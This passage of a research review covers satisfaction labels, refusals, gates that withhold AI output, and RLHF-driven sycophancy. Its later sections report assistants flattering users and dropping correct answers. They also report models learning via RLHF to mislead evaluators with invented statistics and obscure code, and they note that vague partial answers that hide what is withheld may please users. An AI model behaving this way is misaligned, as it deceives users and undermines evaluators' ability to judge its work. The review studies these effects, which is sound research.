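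Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify patterns associated with user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in a small set of Bing Copilot conversations. The resulting rubric was 78% accurate at predicting whether users in other conversations were labeled satisfied or dissatisfied, compared with about 70% for always guessing the more common label. The labels came from users' clicks and don't measure whether the answers were correct.

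When users do complain, they are often right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers a model revised with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the feedback increased the rate at which revisions fixed the problem by 16% to 27%. A strong language model acting as judge frequently failed to recognize the corrected answer, which suggests that some earlier doubts about user feedback came from the way researchers evaluated it. This result is compatible with the 77%, because a complaint can be good evidence of a failure even if most failures never produce one. A predictor that treats complaints as failures and silence as success therefore learns from useful complaints, but also from failures mislabeled as successes because nobody complained.

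### How people rate being turned away

Most research on declines concerns policy refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how these refusals affect whether people keep chatting. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing what the users do next isolates the effect of the refusal. In seven of the 13 combinations of a model and a chat log with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. The study used only prompts that a moderation tool considered at least slightly risky, so it offers little evidence about a system that declines because it expects to fail.

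Continued conversation can be a misleading label for satisfaction. For one model, refusals appeared to make users more likely to send another message, although the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users retrying the refused request. Counting their next message as a good sign would have labeled frustrated users as satisfied.

Refusals reduce votes more than they reduce continued use. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary responses won 36%.

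The wording of a refusal strongly affects user satisfaction. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people requests to make and harmless or harmful motives for making them, then collected 3,840 ratings of the replies. On a 7-point scale, average satisfaction was about 5.5 for a full answer and 2.1 for a flat refusal. Refusals that gave a reason or offered a related resource averaged 2.8. The highest-rated alternative, at 4.1, was "partial compliance", a deliberately vague reply with no mention of anything being withheld. The assigned motives had almost no effect on satisfaction.

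People therefore most liked the refusal that didn't look like one. Zheng and colleagues tested only refusals on policy grounds, but if people react the same way when a system declines because it can't answer, a system trained on satisfaction would do better by padding out a partial answer than by saying that it can't answer the rest. Such a reply may contain nothing false, but it would leave the user without an answer and wouldn't tell them so.

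The experiment by Nahar and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how users rate capability declines. When declines were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When the system declined four times in 18 replies, giving a reason raised satisfaction by only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Participants also did not think the system's remaining answers were any more accurate than those of a system that never declined.

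But declining did not damage the system's reputation much either. At the end of the session, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never declined 0.41 points higher on a 5-point scale. They were also worse than others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

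Declining appears to hurt satisfaction severely when the developer asks for a rating after every reply, but hardly at all when the developer asks once at the end. A single rating at the end is fairer to a cautious system, but it isn't enough on its own to train a model to predict its own failures, because it doesn't show which of the 18 replies went wrong.

### Where satisfaction follows correctness

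Programming is the best case for satisfaction labels, because programmers can read the code, run it and see what happens. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), developers compared pieces of code, with three judging each task. On correctness tasks, the majority chose the right code 84.9% of the time, far better than the readers in Steyvers's experiments could have done. But they spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task, and someone who presses a button to accept a suggestion has usually spent much less. The developers also did worse on qualities that don't show up at once. They chose the more efficient code 74.9% of the time, and according to the paper, general programmers may struggle to judge security.

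Programmers also care about qualities that tests don't measure. *SWE-IF* (2025) evaluated 31 models and found that whether code worked and whether it followed the user's other instructions together predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that language models acting as judges of code completions gave more weight to whether the code worked, and less to whether it was clear, than the developers who decided whether to use it. In chat, the developers cared more than the judges about detail specific to their own problem.

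The strongest argument for satisfaction labels is that a user's reaction is sometimes a better record than the answer key of whether the system did its job. For example, a developer might reject code that passes the test because it ignores the team's conventions, which makes it useless to them. The formula for s(x) − c(x) counts this as a right answer that the user disliked, as if the user had made a mistake, when the problem is that the answer key is too narrow.

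What users prefer can still differ from what helps them. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) had programmers work with seven code models and found discrepancies between their preferences and their measured productivity. People can more easily tell whether a suggestion looks helpful than how long the task would have taken without it.

### How soon the user finds out

Much of the variation between these studies comes down to whether users discover an error before they give their rating. Suppose they do so with probability p. If they haven't discovered it, a wrong answer pleases them as often as a right one, which is a(x). If they have, it pleases them with some lower probability v. Then

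b(x) = (1 − p)a(x) + pv, so a(x) − b(x) = p(a(x) − v).

The information in a satisfaction label is therefore proportional to the chance that the user discovers the error. With a = 0.9 and v = 0.1, a discovery rate of 90% gives b = 0.18 and a difference of 0.72. A rate of 5% gives b = 0.86 and a difference of 0.04. The label is less informative still when users mistake a right answer for a wrong one, or when, like Nahar's participants, they suspect an error but are fairly satisfied anyway, and this calculation leaves out both cases.

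No published study appears to have measured p across a wide range of tasks, so the order below rests partly on judgment.

| Request | When an error comes to light | How surely the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Code the user runs at once | Within seconds | Almost always if it crashes, less often if it runs and gives a wrong result |
| Code the user only reads, or a claim with a link | Within minutes, if the user checks | Fairly often for experts who take their time, rarely for people who don't open the link |
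| Opening hours or a train time | Hours or days later | Almost always, but after the rating |
| Working code with a security flaw | Months later, or never | Rarely, and the user may not trace it to the answer |
| The year a bridge opened | Usually never | Hardly ever |
| Advice that takes the user's side in a quarrel | At no definite moment | Less often the more convincing the advice is |

How likely users are to discover a mistake is separate from how soon they discover it. A user given the wrong train time is almost sure to discover the mistake, but a thumbs-up they gave at home stays in the log. For a rating collected at once, p is therefore close to zero, as it is for the bridge. If the developer waits a day and counts a complaint from the station, p could be much higher for the train time, but it would not change for the bridge.

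## Deployed systems that hold back when they expect a dissatisfied user

People who talk to a voice assistant or write code in an AI-assisted editor react to most outputs within seconds. Several developers have trained predictors on these reactions and use the predictions to decide when to withhold an output. These products are the closest real examples of a system trained on satisfaction labels to predict its own failures. When they withhold an output, the conversational systems ask the user a question and the code editors show nothing, rather than telling the user "I can't help with this".

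### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot for small talk that asks for help when a conversation seems to be going badly. To train a predictor of user satisfaction, they had crowdworkers chat with an early version of the bot and rate each of its messages from 1 to 5. A 1 counted as dissatisfied and a 3 to 5 as satisfied. They discarded the 2s to separate the two classes more cleanly. In later conversations, also with crowdworkers, the predictor scored the partner's satisfaction at every turn. If the score fell below 0.5, the bot apologized and asked what it should have said, and the partner's answer became new training data.

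The predictor scores the bot's last message only after reading the partner's reply to it, and a reply such as "What are you talking about?" makes the failure obvious. Hancock and colleagues point out that satisfaction is hard to estimate from the bot's message alone. A gate that has to act before the user sees the answer can't use the user's reply.

They measured the predictor by its precision (the share of flagged messages that really were bad), its recall (the share of bad messages it flagged) and F1, which combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. F1 was 0.84 with 1,000 training ratings and 0.90 with 40,000. They also tried flagging messages when the model was unsure which reply to choose. This method's best F1 was 0.56, with 0.99 recall and 0.39 precision, which is about what flagging every message would achieve. Small talk often has several good replies, so a model can be unsure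 whether to say it loves or hates seafood when either would do.

This comparison favours the satisfaction predictor, because only the predictor had access to the partner's reaction. It is also weak evidence about questions with a single right answer, where a model's uncertainty is a better guide to its mistakes.

Asking for feedback improved the bot. A version trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 answers to its requests for feedback and 60,000 replies from partners who seemed satisfied raised this to 39.7%. But messages that a partner was likely to accept were often not good enough to copy, and accuracy fell to 22.7% when Hancock and colleagues trained the bot to imitate its own messages that had high predicted satisfaction.

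### Voice assistants that learn from reactions

Amazon uses a predictor of user satisfaction to measure how well its voice assistant Alexa is doing, but the published description doesn't mention using it to withhold responses. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) collected 1.3 million labels by having Alexa ask "Did I answer your question?" after a small random sample of exchanges. Annotators supplied another 500,000. The predictor takes in the request, Alexa's response and the surrounding turns, so it can detect signs such as a user rephrasing the request or interrupting. The researchers removed the satisfaction question and its answer from the input.

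In a check of 4,729 yes-or-no answers, annotators' judgments matched the users' 97.4% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Together, the two figures imply that about 93% of the answers were "yes", so an annotator who marked every exchange as satisfying would have matched the users' answers about 93% of the time.

Alexa also doesn't ask its question when the user has interrupted or ended the exchange, or when Alexa has said "I'm sorry..." or given no response. The users' labels therefore leave out many bad failures and every case where Alexa declined to answer. This is the selective labels problem again, and Amazon addresses it by having annotators judge the missing cases from the record. A predictor trained only on annotators' labels found 47% of the dissatisfying exchanges in a test set that mixed both kinds of label. Adding a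 second predictor trained on users' answers raised this to 60%, and a slightly smaller share of the flagged exchanges were false alarms. The annotators judged whether the user was satisfied, so neither kind of label measures correctness directly.

DuerOS, a voice assistant made by the Chinese company Baidu, asks a clarifying question instead of giving its draft response if predicted user satisfaction is below a threshold. Shen, He and colleagues (2025) describe the predictor in *Reward-Driven Interaction*. Its inputs are the recent conversation, the draft response and several possible transcriptions of the user's speech. It was trained on 32 million exchanges, with labels from a simple model that infers satisfaction from what users did next.

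Much of this input is evidence about whether the answer is correct. If the possible transcriptions differ widely, the system may have transcribed the request incorrectly. If the user asked for a piece of music and the draft response is a short video with the same title, the mismatch is detectable before the user reacts. The user would also notice this mistake at once, so satisfaction labels should follow correctness fairly closely for requests like this.

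Even so, the predictor missed most failures. After a month of use, the researchers examined 1,000 sessions and found about 330 with a dissatisfied user. The predictor had caught about 100 of these. Speech recognition errors accounted for about half of those it missed. Only 24% of the missed cases came from media requests, the most common kind, and the rest came from areas such as general questions, where the predictor had less training data. On a separate test set labelled by experts, it caught only about 9% of dissatisfied cases when at least 85% of its alarms had to be right. Its AUC on the same set was 0.79, so a predictor that ranks cases fairly well overall can still flag few for a gate to act on when the threshold is strict.

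Shen and colleagues then improved the training and compared the old and new predictors on live users for two weeks. Annotators judged 1,000 sampled requests from each group and found 68.4% satisfactory with the old predictor and 70.1% with the new one. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.1, so it could easily be chance. Both groups had a gate, so the test doesn't measure how much the clarifying questions themselves helped.

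### When to show a programmer a suggestion

A code completion tool shows a suggestion in grey text at the cursor, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore by typing on. Either reaction gives the developers a label. In 2022 Thakkar, in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered the software that connects GitHub Copilot to a code editor and found a small filter. It computes a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion and how long ago. If the score is below 15%, the editor doesn't send a request to the language model. The filter runs before the model generates a suggestion, so the score can't be based on the suggestion's quality.

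Some of the filter's weights are easy to explain. An opening bracket before the cursor raises the score, and a closing bracket lowers it because the code is then more likely to be complete. PHP raises the score more than Python does, for no clear reason. The training label isn't public, but in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that it was whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. GitHub (2023) reported that a filter of this kind reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

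Mozannar and colleagues worked out when such a filter should hide a suggestion, taking the programmer's time as the thing to save. Let s be the probability that the programmer accepts, V the time needed to read the suggestion, D the delay while the model generates it, E the time spent editing it after accepting, and W the time needed to write the code by hand. If a rejected suggestion leaves W unchanged, the expected time with the suggestion is

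D + V + sE + (1 − s)W.

Without it, the time is W. The suggestion therefore saves s(W − E) − V − D, which is positive when

s > (V + D)/(W − E),

provided that editing takes less time than writing. Suppose the programmer waits one second, reads for five, and would need 10 seconds to edit the suggestion or 40 to write the code. The threshold is then 6/30, or 20%.

In principle this rule accounts for wrong code, because E includes all the time needed to get an accepted suggestion working. If one accepted suggestion in ten contains a bug that takes five minutes to find and fix, the average editing time rises from 10 seconds to 40. Accepting then saves no time, and the tool should hide the suggestion no matter how likely the programmer is to accept it.

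But Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, and they considered editing and writing times even harder to estimate. Their filter therefore only compares the probability of acceptance with fixed thresholds. It doesn't account for the harm a hidden bug causes, since a programmer who hasn't noticed the bug accepts the code anyway.

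The filter works in two stages. The first predictor uses the existing code and the programmer's recent actions to decide the clear cases before Copilot generates anything. If a programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for example, there is little point in generating another. In the remaining cases, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second predictor that also takes the suggestion as input decides whether to show it. Adding this input raises the AUC for predicting acceptance from 0.63 to 0.78. Adding the programmer's identity and training on other sessions by the same people raised it only to 0.795.

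Applied to past sessions, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions. Programmers had rejected 94.7% of those, compared with 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so the filter is clearly better than hiding suggestions at random. It would also have hidden about 6% of the suggestions that programmers accepted. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%, but it would have hidden about a fifth of the accepted suggestions.

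The test only replayed old logs, so it can't show whether programmers would have worked faster. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that brings a hidden suggestion back.

### Why acceptance favours fragments

In the fragment test described earlier, an acceptance predictor often scored the beginning of a correct program above the whole program. This may be because a longer suggestion has more chances to include a line the programmer doesn't want. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time and a ten-line suggestion only 35%. A tool that maximized acceptance would offer the ten lines one at a time, even if the programmer would rather have them all at once.

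When the prompt contained only a description of the task, the bias towards short fragments disappeared, and the top-scoring fragments were spread almost evenly over all lengths. The predictor still didn't tend to score the complete solution highest, although that would have been the best one to show. The researchers also used a simplified predictor with no information about the programmer's session. Every fragment came from a correct program, so the test didn't compare right code with wrong code.

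GitHub later described a similar problem with Copilot in *The road to better completions*. The company said it originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and runs candidate models' suggestions against tests before release. When it used reinforcement learning to improve the suggestions, an early version made them too long by padding them with comments.

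### What happened when filters went live

Filters that look useful on past data can do less well in live use. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) compared four such filters with no filter in a tool used by 34 developers over two weeks. The best filter held back 34% of requests and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged, at 1.44% compared with 1.42% without a filter. The other three lowered it. The live test also let the tool make suggestions at points in the code where developers previously had to ask for them, so the mix of requests differed from that in the filters' training data.

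*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, a 2026 paper, reports randomized tests in a commercial editor, where the filter raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that the tool completed. Judged by acceptance rate alone, the tool would seem to have improved, even though it was doing less of the programmers' work.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) report a much larger increase in acceptance rate in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*. Their filter uses measures of the programmer's activity, such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands and recent acceptances, and has no access to the text of the code or the suggestion. For its labels, the researchers used 2,318 suggestions and counted one as rejected if the programmer asked for another or did nothing for 30 seconds. Once turned on, the filter blocked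 about 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

Removing bad suggestions can't account for all of that increase. Even if programmers would have rejected every suggestion the filter blocked, the rate would have risen only to 18.4/0.65, or 28.3%. Perhaps fewer interruptions made people more willing to accept the remaining suggestions, or their work changed. The study can't separate these explanations because it had only nine active users and compared the periods before and after the filter was added.

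### Predicting acceptance without reading the suggestion

The most accurate predictor has no information about the suggestion it is scoring. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained the predictor on the first 80% of the records and tested it on the most recent 20%, where it was right 97.3% of the time.

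The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that developers rejected about 90% of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. The predictor was wrong only 2.7% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for that rule. On a version of the test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time. The company's existing filter, which uses features such as the number of lines before the cursor, was right only 57.4% of the time on the original test, far less often than a rule that hid every suggestion would have been.

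The predictor's 12 inputs describe the developer's recent history, the project's history and the version of the editor. Removing the editor version lowered accuracy the most, by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 6.5. The company told the researchers that newer editor versions tended to come with newer models, so the researchers used the editor version as a stand-in for the model version. Developers accepted suggestions more often in older versions. The company attributed this to changes in programming libraries since the model's training data was collected, which made its suggestions less relevant.

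The editor version may therefore carry some information, but only about the average quality of everything that version produces. Two suggestions made for the same developer, in the same project and editor, at the same time would get the same score even if one worked and the other didn't.

Jiang and colleagues considered features of the suggestion, such as its length and its similarity to the code before it, but dropped them because they didn't differ significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found that information about the suggestion helped a great deal, but their predictor used a much richer description, including a numerical representation of the code's content and Copilot's confidence in it. This may explain the difference.

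### A gate built into the model

The company Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. Cursor chose not to put a separate filter in front of this model. As Jackson and colleagues describe, the company used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to make a suggestion or stay silent. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns zero. If the programmer would accept with probability s, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

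0.75s − 0.25(1 − s) = s − 0.25.

The expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive only when s is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows suggestions only above that threshold. Streeter's formula L/(R + L) gives the same threshold with a gain R of 0.75 and a loss L of 0.25, although the gain here comes from the user accepting the suggestion rather than from the suggestion being correct. The reward in the real product also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

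No part of this system has to output a probability. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learns internally to estimate the chance of acceptance, or at least whether it exceeds 25%, but they don't report a test of this. Cursor can therefore measure how often the model stays silent, but it can't check the calibration of the model's estimates as it could with a separate predictor.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted almost exactly as many suggestions per request as before. Most of the gain could have come from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, because removing 21% of the old suggestions, all of them ones programmers would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. The new model could also have lost some good suggestions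 and improved others, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which happened.

Cursor collects new reactions and updates the model about every two hours, so changes in the model or its users soon show up in the labels. But the reward for showing nothing is always zero, whether or not the programmer would have wanted the suggestion. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's choices, which should lead it to show a few suggestions it would normally hold back. Reactions to these provide some of the labels that a fixed threshold would never collect.

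### What the predictors know about the user and about the answer

De Moor and colleagues say a programmer might reject a suggestion because the model can't produce a good one or because the programmer doesn't want one at that moment. Only the first is a failure of the model's ability. The predictors differ in how much evidence their inputs provide about each reason.

| Predictor | Information about the user | Information about the answer |
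|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Hancock and colleagues) | The partner's reply to the message | The message |
| Alexa (Park and colleagues) | Surrounding turns, including rephrasing and interruptions | The response |
| DuerOS (Shen and colleagues) | Recent turns | The draft response and its match with the request |
| Copilot's filter (Thakkar) | Reaction to the last suggestion, and when | None |
| Two-stage filter (Mozannar and colleagues) | The last five actions | None at first, then the full suggestion |
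| Activity filter (Al Awad and colleagues) | Typing, pauses, commands and recent acceptances | None |
| Acceptance predictor (Jiang and colleagues) | Past acceptance by developer and project | Editor version only |
| Cursor Tab (Jackson and colleagues) | The state of the user's code | The suggestion, which the same model writes |

Suppose that Copilot's next suggestion has an 80% chance of being correct. A programmer concentrating on a difficult function might accept 10% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones, while another exploring an unfamiliar library might accept 70% and 50%. The formula for s(x) gives an acceptance probability of 9% for the first programmer and 66% for the second. A gate with a 15% threshold would therefore show the suggestion only to the second programmer, although the model is equally likely to be right in both cases. This fits the earlier finding by Mozannar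 and colleagues that acceptance is much easier to predict with information about what programmers were doing at the time.

This may be the right behaviour for a code editor. An unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer even if the code is perfect, and hiding it does little harm because the programmer can carry on typing. In that case, the acceptance label measures what the tool's developers care about, which a correctness label would miss. Acceptance is still an imperfect measure, since a rejected suggestion can help, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name.

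None of these studies tested its predictor against correctness labels. They show that developers can predict users' reactions well enough to change what users see, but they don't measure how many hidden suggestions would have worked or how many accepted ones were wrong. For code, researchers could measure both by inserting the suggestions into the projects and running the tests.

The case for hiding correct answers is also weaker when the user has asked for an answer. Copilot has a separate panel that programmers open to request suggestions, and Thakkar found no sign of the filter there. De Moor and colleagues likewise trained their filters to let through every request that a developer had made by hand, even if the developer then rejected the result. Every message to a chat assistant is a request of this kind. If developers attached a predictor like Copilot's to a chat assistant, it could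 block a correct answer because the user had disliked the previous one. If the assistant then told the user "I can't help with this", that would be false.

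## Evidence that training on annotators' preferences produces sycophancy

Most of the predictors in code editors and voice assistants only control which outputs a user sees. In RLHF, developers use a predictor of approval, the reward model, to change the outputs themselves. If people approve of answers partly because they agree with them, RLHF should produce sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Most of the research concerns feedback from annotators, who ought to be more careful than users clicking a thumbs-up.

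### What annotators rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user objected. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user, even a hesitant one, lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

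To test whether annotators had encouraged sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, each labeled with the answer the annotator preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the annotator preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

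Annotators therefore rewarded both agreement and truth. To test which mattered more when the two conflicted, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer probably scored higher partly because it was more polished, since it was the best of 4,096 candidates and the correction gave no details. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

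Crowdworkers showed the same pattern. They preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the people who held the misconceptions, and could not look anything up.

### Some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell

A preference for some sycophantic answers doesn't guarantee that training will make a model more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that Claude 2's reward model scores highest. With N up to 32, this made the model less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer and less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, repeated mistakes and feedback slanted towards the user's opinion both became more common.

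The same reward model thus increased one kind of sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, depending on the method, the starting model and the prompts. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and earlier fine-tuning probably contributed, but that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out.

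When the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation their reward model was scoring, best-of-N selection consistently produced less sycophantic answers. The reward model had evidently learned more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which training makes a model agree more with users. They consider requests in which the user conveys a false belief, and set A = 1 if an answer endorses the belief and A = 0 if it corrects it. They define a model's sycophancy as the average of A over these requests and the model's answers to them, which excludes mistakes unrelated to the user's belief.

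RLHF raises the reward r while keeping the model close to the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The optimization pressure, β, is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 2, and 83% with β = 3. If corrections got the extra point instead, β = 1 would reduce agreement to 8%.

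Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. In general, sycophancy rises on a request exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Under weak pressure (small β), this amounts to comparing the two average rewards. Under strong pressure (large β), a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with β = 0.5 agreement falls to 45%. With β = 2 it rises to 85% because training heavily favors the agreeing answers that score 3, and a developer who checked only average rewards would miss this.

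The starting model matters too. If it almost never endorses a certain false belief, training has little to amplify.

### From annotators' choices to the reward

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, and only pairs with one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them can teach it to favour either kind. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they prefer it. If the reward model can fit the annotators' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds is positive.

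Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing answers earn less reward on average than a correction. Suppose annotators compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer each of nine to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, 1% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and about −4.6 for the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so the correction has the higher average reward.

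Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. They did not test this. If they are right, training on satisfaction labels should produce more sycophancy than training on annotators' labels, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

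Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the example with a one-point advantage for agreement, λ is one point and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty prevents an increase but does not remove the sycophancy that was there before. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false, so some information about correctness has to come from outside the preference labels. Shapira and colleagues derived the correction mathematically and left the test of whether it preserves the other benefits of RLHF for later work.

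Researchers tested whether optimizing for a learned reward amplifies sycophancy. They added wrong suggestions and objections to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. On these prompts, best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic as N grew, while on the others it made the model less sycophantic. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. The 30% to 40% figure comes from answers written under instructions to agree or to correct, so it may differ for answers a model would give without those instructions.

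### When the judge can't see the evidence

Sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues define it, requires the user to reveal a belief. A model could also win approval by making its own mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. For this task, they used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward after finding that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

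Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, and had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The last column gives the share of wrong answers they accepted, on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
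| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed every test the evaluators tried, even when the code was wrong. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

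The share of wrong answers accepted is an estimate of b, the probability that a wrong answer pleases the judge, so training on approval appears to have made later approval labels less informative. With the general reward, about half the answers were right both before and after training, so a − b, the difference in approval rates between right and wrong answers, is roughly one minus twice the evaluators' error rate. This difference fell from 0.18 to 0.04. A failure predictor trained on these evaluators' approval would have had almost no information about correctness to learn from.

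But the question-answering experiment had serious flaws, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward models scored each argument from only the question and the two possible answers, without the story, and so could not recognize a correct answer. The answering model received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that average about 5,000, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The answering model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and in a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

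Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training against the general reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

Missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must have had some effect, and they did not separate the two. They also reran only the general-reward setting. They found that about a third of the prompts in the programming experiment were cut short, but they did not repeat that training. A model can become more accurate and still make its mistakes harder to notice, but they ran no human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining wrong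 answers are.

Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often can't read everything either. Their paper didn't mention this, and the limit is unrealistic for a well-run annotation project, but it is realistic for many users. Someone who asks when a bridge opened can judge only whether the answer sounds right, like the reward model that wasn't given the story. The original and corrected experiments together suggest that approval can teach a model to be accurate when the judge has the evidence, and is most likely to reward plausible mistakes when the judge doesn't. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish annotator feedback from user feedback, and accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

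### How much was there before RLHF

A few developers have released their models at every stage of training, so researchers can now locate more precisely where sycophancy originates. The usual stages are pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. For preference training, many open models use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of RLHF. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

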